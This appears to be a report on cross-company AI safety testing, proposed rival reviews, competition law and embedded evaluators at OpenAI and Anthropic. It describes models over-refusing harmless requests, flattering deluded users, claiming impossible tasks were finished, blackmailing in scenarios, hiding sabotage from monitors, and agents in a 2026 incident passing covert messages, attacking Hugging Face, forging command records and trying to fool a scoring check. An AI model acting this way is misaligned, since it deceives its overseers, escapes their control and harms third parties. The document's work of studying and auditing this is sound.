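o3's caution led it to wrongly refuse harmless requests in about 4% of these conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one, o3 had been given the role of a company's security assistant but refused to review a requirements document.

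The testers also found sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in models from both companies. A model would typically advise a deluded user to seek help, then start encouraging the delusion after the user ignored the advice a few times. This was most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues considered o3 the best of the six, but even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's story about a murderous oncologist, which grew to include several other killings and organised crime.

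OpenAI focused more on whether models follow their instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are rewordings of a request meant to get round a model's refusal training. It asked each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic marker. For example, a landlord asked how to turn away disabled tenants while sounding professional. Opus 4 explained how to treat all applicants equally, and the marker counted this as a failure.

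Claude's main real weakness was answering harmful questions phrased in the past tense. Both Claude models explained how people had promoted racism "in the past", a question that o3 and o4-mini resisted. But o4-mini also answered a past-tense question about how restaurant owners used to fool health inspectors, and described forging a year of temperature logs.

The largest difference was in how the models handled factual questions without internet access. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more. On another set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so the main difference was how often they attempted an answer. Suppose two models each get half of their attempted answers right. If one answers 30 questions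 out of 100 and the other answers them all, the first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives 50. A hospital would presumably prefer the first, while the second would suit uses where wrong answers do little harm.

OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research on 13 simulated jobs in which a model could benefit from breaking a rule and lying about it. It ran each job 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 did this least often, and Opus 4 and o4-mini did it most often. In one job, o3 identified a programming task as impossible but claimed to have finished it. OpenAI's averages showed almost no difference between the two companies' models, although the Indian newspaper Mint later reported that Anthropic's had been more likely to deceive testers in the exercise.

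### How each company's tools affected the results

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used tests they had built for their own models, and such tests can make a competitor's model look better than it is. OpenAI's staff found some of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then sent the same prompts to Claude, which may have different weak points. Anthropic had designed a set of blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

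The software around the tests can have the opposite effect. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a program it had written for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to alter the blackmail scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% aren't comparable with those of the other models. In a test of hiding sabotage from a monitor, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps.

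Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a precise ranking or as an estimate of how often the models misbehave in real use. OpenAI added that some models had detected they were in a test, which may have changed their behavior.

Neither company seems to have used the exercise to damage its competitor. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, and OpenAI pointed out the marking errors that had lowered Claude's scores. The companies showed each other their results before publishing them, which probably prevented some misunderstandings, but readers can't tell whether either side changed anything as a result.

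The exercise revealed almost nothing about how either company works. The testers used finished models through the same API as paying customers and didn't see release approvals or incident reports. GPT-4.1 helped with bombs, which could mean that OpenAI had never tested for this, that its tests had missed it, or that OpenAI knew and was relying on filters that Anthropic didn't test. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that it knew about at least part of the problem. To find out which explanation was right, Anthropic would have needed OpenAI's dated test results and the record of its decision to release the model.

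Access of this kind is also easy to lose. Wired reported at the start of August 2025, after the testing but before the results came out, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools, and that its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests and benchmarks. Both companies could be telling the truth, since an engineer can use the same account to test Claude and to write code with it. Separate accounts, used only for testing, would make such disputes less likely.

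### The agreement discussed in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Under the agreement, each would get API access to the models the other sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

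Reports disagree about what happened next. In *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, Mint and Rai (2026) wrote that the companies were still negotiating. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) wrote on 24 September that they had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", quoting coverage from The AI Daily Brief. All these accounts seem to derive from The Information's article, whose headline refers to the talks in the past tense. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. The talks evidently got far enough to involve lawyers, but none of these reports establishes that the companies signed anything or formally gave up.

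The reasons are also unknown. Ehsan suggests several obstacles to any such deal, including trade secrets, the legal risk of receiving a warning, and distillation (training a cheaper model on the replies of a better one). These are his own guesses, in an article for Microsoft investors. Trade secrets would be a stronger explanation if the draft had included unreleased models, but the testers would have sent questions to products already on sale, perhaps with fewer filters.

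The promise not to keep data could make findings hard to prove. Anthropic might find that an OpenAI model gave out bomb instructions, delete the reply as required, and then have no proof if OpenAI denied the problem. The companies could let a neutral party keep the replies that support a finding, and delete the rest.

### Musk's proposal for reviews before release

If rivals test only released models, customers may find a fault before the reviewers do. In an interview published on 23 July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, quotes him as saying that this way "competitors can keep each other honest". Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company failed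 to deal with a flagged problem. Musk argued that officials who don't build these systems would find it hard to judge whether one is ready for release.

Musk gave more detail at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September. According to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026), he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, three or four leading Chinese companies and his own company to take part. Each would run its own safety tests on the others' models and raise the alarm if it found something worrying. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover deception and help with biological or nuclear weapons, among other things. Musk compared the idea to having someone else proofread a book, since authors tend to miss their own mistakes. He admitted the method might not be perfect but said it would make finding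 problems far more likely. The other companies had not agreed to it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Musk is right that rivals have the skill. The 2025 exercise also supports his point about blind spots, since OpenAI said some of Anthropic's scenarios covered situations outside OpenAI's own priorities. With nine companies in the scheme, eight would review each model. If each independently had a 30% chance of finding a certain serious flaw, at least one would find it 94% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the companies, like code reviewers, would tend to miss the same things.

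More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each of the eight independently had a 10% chance of raising the alarm about a harmless model, 57% of harmless models would set off at least one alarm. Even honest reviewers could raise false alarms, because many results are open to interpretation, as OpenAI found with its automatic marker. But reviewers would also have a motive to choose the more alarming interpretation. At the same conference, Musk said that Anthropic and OpenAI are so evenly matched that a pause by one could hand the advantage to the other. If so, a reviewer would benefit from delaying a competitor by even a week.

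Supporters can reply that public alarms can be checked. A reviewer could be required to hand over the exact messages it sent and the replies it received, so that someone else could repeat the test. A company that kept raising alarms based on findings nobody could reproduce would soon lose credibility, and would have to expect the same treatment when its own next model was reviewed. But the fear of retaliation could also make reviewers too lenient. Ehsan worries that two dominant laboratories could end up certifying each other, which would hurt smaller companies without doing much for safety.

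The reviews would also take a lot of time. If each of the nine companies released a model every two months, each would have to review 48 models a year, or nearly one a week. By Charnock and colleagues' estimate, Musk's week or two would usually be enough to find only obvious weaknesses. Drawing two or three reviewers by lot for each major release and giving them longer would probably be better. The lottery would also stop a company from choosing a friendly reviewer.

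A competitor with early access to an unreleased model learns what is coming and roughly when, so it could rush out its own product or cut its prices. It might also use the model's replies to train its own. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the second risk but not the first. Six large companies already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they don't share unreleased models. Musk's AI company isn't a member, so he could start by having it join. Including Chinese companies, as he plans, would be the hardest to arrange, because American companies would also have to comply with export controls.

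A warning from a competitor could also expose a company to legal claims. Musk said that if a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". He considers this an advantage because it would give the company a strong reason to fix the problem. But its lawyers might prefer to stay out of the scheme so that no such warning arrives, or ask reviewers to telephone instead of writing. Ehsan concludes that the only fair solution is to make the reviews compulsory for everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, was more enthusiastic and called testing by rivals "the smartest safety idea in months". Taking part could also help a company in court. If it can show that it reproduced and fixed a fault within days of a warning, it will probably look better than a competitor that never let anyone check.

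### What competition law allows rivals to share

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. For most other cooperation, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

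A safety motive doesn't necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept this as a justification.

The table gives a rough idea of the antitrust risk when one AI company shares different things with another.

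| What the company shares or promises | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous reply from the other company's released model | Low | It helps fix a fault and reveals no business plans |
| Its own safety tests | Low | Both companies can still compete as before |
| Early access to its next model | Medium | It reveals what the company is about to sell |
| Planned prices or release dates | High | Competitors could coordinate their launches |
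| A promise to delay a model if a rival objects | Very high | A court could see it as an agreement to limit output |

Musk's plan is therefore legally safer if each company decides alone how to respond to a warning. If nine competitors agreed that nobody could release a model until every reviewer was satisfied, their safety rule would be stricter but much harder to defend in court.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, including experiments and the exchange of research information. If the companies notify the authorities within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual three times the loss. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research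 doesn't need. It is also less clear whether two companies that simply test each other's products are doing joint research. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the protection as partial and recommends involving the government.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written a few days earlier that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". They don't necessarily disagree, because Amodei was discussing agreements to slow development, which are much riskier than sharing test results. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on loss of control over AI systems,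 cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, but that it had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

The companies could reduce the risk by sending their tests to a neutral intermediary, which would run them and give each company only the results for its own models. Sending both companies a combined average would protect neither, because each could use its own score to work out the other's. The intermediary also has to keep business plans out of its messages, since competitors can break the law by coordinating through a third party.

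A narrow agreement between two companies might read:

> Each company may test the other's released models through accounts it uses only for testing. It reports any serious fault, with the exact messages and replies, to the other company and a neutral assessor. The assessor keeps the evidence and repeats the test within five working days. The tester deletes all other replies within 30 days. The companies do not discuss prices, customers, unreleased models or release dates. Each decides alone whether to change or withdraw a model.

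An assessor would make it harder for the testing laboratory to exaggerate a fault and for the model's owner to deny one. A company could still ignore a warning, but the assessor would have a dated record that the company had received it.

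## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

An assessor can record the day a company received a warning, but can learn what happened next only from the company's own messages, approvals and staff. In the case of the engineer who loosened the hospital's dose filter without asking anyone, the hospital's specialist could find the looser filter in the code and confirm through tests that it lets more doses through. But to learn that a colleague had objected in the team's chat two days earlier, or that a manager had told the colleague to stop holding up the release, the specialist would need the chat, the release records and an hour with that colleague.

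Few companies will send an outsider records of a skipped test or a rule that someone waived for one urgent launch, so some evaluators now read them on site. In 2026 OpenAI let outside evaluators in to attack its monitoring system, then to investigate an accident, and finally for a longer programme with four organisations.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could break into software. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, and Greenblatt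 works for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

The outside evaluators received a copy of the message board the agents had used, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the attack.

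Without the extra visits, the investigators would have left after two days, having seen about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw. They started with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

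To check that the larger set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages, although most transcripts were missing small pieces. The hospital could copy this method with little effort by collecting 100 replies from its patients' phones and looking for each one in the supplier's log.

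### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret code. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, that weakness can't be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, some discovered that they could leave each other messages in the names of folders on a shared server that stored software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

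Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret codes. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to fool this program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have just handed in the codes.

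In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They should still concern an auditor who relies on logs, because a more skilful forgery would be much harder to find.

The investigators also had far too much to read themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than two million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at two million tokens each, they would contain nearly two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute full-time would need about 65 years to finish. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI gave them.

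These assistants made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The assistants all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose. Having another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, for the same reason that a code reviewer should avoid the model the supplier uses.

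### The questions outside the investigation

Despite these problems, the report gives a detailed and fairly convincing account of what the agents did. It covers what people at OpenAI did in much less detail, and an audit of safety practices would have to examine that first.

The dates in the report suggest where to look. On 26 June an agent gained full control of the package server, where agents were already leaving each other messages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents control, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were sending messages through the server again within 20 hours of the first new runs.

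An auditor would want to know who approved the restart, whether that person had heard about the messages, and what had convinced them that the repair was good enough. Several researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The auditor would also want to know when each researcher found out and whom they told. There may be good answers, since fixing the flaw that gave agents control of the server was an obvious priority and the messages may have come to light only later.

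The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators didn't cover any of this. It listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repairs.

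The Decoder reports that METR called on AI companies that summer to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including how the agents' "motives" arose in training. The agreement covered neither that question nor whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to force OpenAI to hand over records that the investigators had no right to request.

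The dates covered were also limited. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report says OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from the second week. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which is a sensible place to end a study of that attack. But judging whether OpenAI could control its agents also requires looking at the following week. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

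OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the incident, and OpenAI says it also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before it came out and had no mandate to check it. Both reports appeared on 26 August, the investigators' at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37, and a hurried reader could easily assume that the investigators had confirmed OpenAI's account.

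### What OpenAI removed

The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI said it did this to protect intellectual property.

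According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't judge the missing passages themselves, so it helps that people who have read them say how much they matter.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. They were unusually frank about the pressure they felt. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next accident. They say this affected some of their drafting decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt them, though a customer should probably keep the pressure in mind when reading the calmer passages.

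A small deletion from an evaluator's report can remove evidence that someone auditing a company's practices would want. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models, made recommendations, and later described how OpenAI had followed them up. The description originally compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version, but OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, and says its conclusions didn't change. Still, comparing a draft with the final version is one of the best ways to find out whether a company acted on advice.

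### Attacking the monitoring system

Two other evaluators, one from METR and one from Redwood, were inside OpenAI for some of the same weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that from 21 July to 11 August they tried to get past the system that monitors what OpenAI's agents do inside the company. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

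The evaluators found several new weaknesses. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get round its restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

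Working inside the company let the evaluators test its internal monitor. A customer can't do this from outside, because a customer's messages never pass through the monitor. But the evaluators tested the system in place on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings describe a version that OpenAI has since partly replaced.

The public also learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary as well, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently say what it had removed. They expect more openness in future. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a full description of the weaknesses would help anyone trying to exploit them, including, perhaps, a later model that encountered it in its training data. But that doesn't justify withholding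 the number of any findings OpenAI removed, or how serious they were.

### METR's work on Anthropic

Anthropic had given METR a similar task a few months earlier. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. At OpenAI, two people also found weaknesses in three weeks. Both efforts were too small for a customer to use the results to decide which company has the better monitor.

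METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. One section of the February 2026 report covered AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up the development of even more powerful systems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people use its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

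A larger survey wouldn't help if engineers misjudge how much faster the model makes them. To measure the speedup, someone has to compare how long similar jobs took with and without the model, using the project records.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. METR found Anthropic's argument weak, which doesn't establish that the risk was high. But Anthropic had presumably put its best case in the report, so a business partner who had taken that case on trust now had a reason to ask for better evidence.

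METR published its review of the equivalent August report's section on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and its review of the section on AI research on 5 November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says outside evaluators have helped people understand the companies' work. It adds that a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development had worried people in the field. METR's reviews, however, each appeared two or three months after the August report, and by then a customer may be using a newer model.

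### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are laboratories that study how AI models behave and what happens inside them.

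The table relies mainly on the terms that the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove evidence |
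| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, its transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests of trained models are good enough | The tests, their results, selected models, safety documents and researchers | Findings, except those about models OpenAI uses only internally |
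| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can accidentally reward cheating. METR may decide what to look for within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on what it will cover.

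Apollo's assessment is the easiest to follow because it tests four stated claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that they don't try to even in hard tests, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months.

A single attempt in the logs would refute the third claim, but Apollo and OpenAI first have to agree on what counts as subversion. The agents in July went to great lengths to fool a scoring program, yet Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI could classify fooling the program as cheating on a test, while Apollo could see it as practice for subversion. Apollo also sees only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If it finds no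 attempts, it can't rule them out for the months it didn't see.

Zvi complains that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he is mostly right. Apollo will test whether a safeguard works, and METR may do so again, but neither is assigned to check whether anyone skipped a required test. After Transluce's first assessment, which lasts six weeks, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a follow-up over about eight weeks in early 2027. The follow-up comes closest to such a check because it would look at how test results influence the decision to release a model, which is where evaluators would be most likely to find a rule that people ignore under pressure.

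### Interviews and internal messages

The sharpest criticism is about whom the assessors may talk to. Apollo can speak to employees on a list OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to them at all.

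Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example let slip to a team working under these terms that people share the emergency password on busy weekends. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and the logs wouldn't show the sharing. The team could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and that this limited the team's conclusions, but it couldn't mention the password.

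The rule has some merit. An engineer may be repeating gossip or describing a practice that ended a year ago, and the company should be able to correct such mistakes before publication. Assessors should look for a second source anyway. But a better rule would give the company two weeks to produce evidence against the statement, after which the assessors could publish it as one employee's account. That would correct the same mistakes without letting the company block a true statement by not responding.

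The list of approved names does more harm, since the person with the most to tell is unlikely to be on it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. She may well be right about the tools, since testers in 2025 could not study an unreleased model for four months, as this team can. But the team still can't simply walk over to another employee and ask why a test was late.

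According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where its staff message each other. This is probably the most serious gap in access for an audit of practices. Test results and release records can show that a model failed a test and was later released, but the staff's debate over what to do in between takes place in chat.

OpenAI has reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack, which contains remarks about colleagues' health, advice from lawyers and plans for products. The company is also facing several lawsuits. But it could give assessors limited access. They could name a decision, such as the restart on 7 July, and ask for every message about it from the week before. A neutral lawyer could remove the private and legally protected messages and tell the assessors how many there were. Courts handle company email in much the same way.

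### Disputes over independence

Before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Boise State Public Radio confirms the dismissals and reports that the three later worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised.

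Recently dismissed employees know the company well, but they also have reason to be angry with it. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, current employees will have noticed that a man who dealt with outside investigators is no longer there. Some may now hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor, even if nobody at OpenAI intends that.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an investigation can't be independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of what the investigators see. It also objects that OpenAI approves the members of many of the teams and gives each assessor different terms. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI. The objection about different terms is weaker than the others, because an assessor studying a training run needs different material from one studying a set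 of tests. But the differing terms do make the four reports hard to compare, and readers may assume that all four organisations looked at the same things.

CNA notes that AI companies still worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Outside organisations can also be hacked. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its computers, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. OpenAI's rules about escorts and devices are a sensible response to these risks. Restricting interviews protects secrets less well, because an employee on the approved list can reveal a secret as easily as anyone else.

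METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation apart from the free computing, and in the six months to mid-August it raised commitments of around $71 million. It can financially afford to annoy OpenAI, but it can't investigate the company without an invitation, which gives OpenAI more influence over it than a fee would.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, since Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. This work could make the models safer than any of the other three assessments will. But a company that helps fix a system is badly placed to tell outsiders how good the fixes are, so customers should treat Goodfire's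 results like a supplier's own engineering report.

Accenture would have a similar conflict if Faculty, its AI company, assessed Anthropic, because Accenture is one of Anthropic's commercial partners. Accenture's consultants earn money when clients adopt Claude, and a bad report from Faculty could lose them business. At the least, the report should state on its first page how much Accenture's business with Anthropic is worth, and someone outside Accenture should choose the questions.

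Control over the timing of publication is harder to settle. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the seven principles OpenAI set out in September for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly do this, and they usually set a deadline. Without one, the company can delay publication by taking a long time over the repair. Findings about practices rarely need any delay, because an attacker can't do much with the fact that two managers waived a test in June, but can use an unrepaired hole in the monitoring system.

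### What a customer can do with such programmes

The cheapest option is to read what the evaluators publish. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale, took part in the attack, so the investigation would be directly relevant if the hospital's booking assistant ran on that model. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's filters for the test, and the hospital's assistant has no reason to hack anything. But the hospital could still ask its supplier whether the assistant shares a server with other customers' agents, and whether anyone would notice if it started leaving messages there. Without the report, the hospital's IT manager probably wouldn't have thought to ask.

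The hospital can't learn from the report whether its supplier listens to warnings. To find out, it would have to send somebody. It can't afford six days of investigation with $400,000 worth of computing, but a specialist could learn enough in two days at the supplier by following three events from beginning to end: the last time the filter failed, the last time someone switched it off, and the last complaint from a nurse. For each one, she would ask for everything staff wrote in the week before and the week after. Then she would talk to the person who first noticed the problem and to someone who wasn't on the supplier's list of interviewees.

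She should choose the three events herself, from the supplier's complete list of incidents and the hospital's own complaints. If a nurse complained about a dose in March and the supplier's list has no entry for March, the evaluator knows before the first interview that the list is missing a complaint.

A larger customer, such as a cloud company that sells a laboratory's models, can make embedded evaluation a condition of the contract. The programmes at OpenAI suggest that the customer should insist on letting assessors choose whom they interview and letting employees approach them without telling a manager. The laboratory can remove trade secrets from the report, but the assessors should always be able to say that it removed something and how much that affects their conclusions. They should also be able to follow a problem that began before the agreed dates or continued after them, because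 the events of interest at OpenAI in July 2026 continued for at least six days after the investigation ended.

The laboratory would resist most of this, and might reasonably offer the customer's assessors a full report and the public a shorter one. The customer could accept that if its own engineers may read the parts that concern the product it sells. The customer should also pay for the assessors to return for a day or two after the laboratory says it has fixed everything. METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs to its monitoring system, although repeating the attacks would probably have taken much less time than finding them did.
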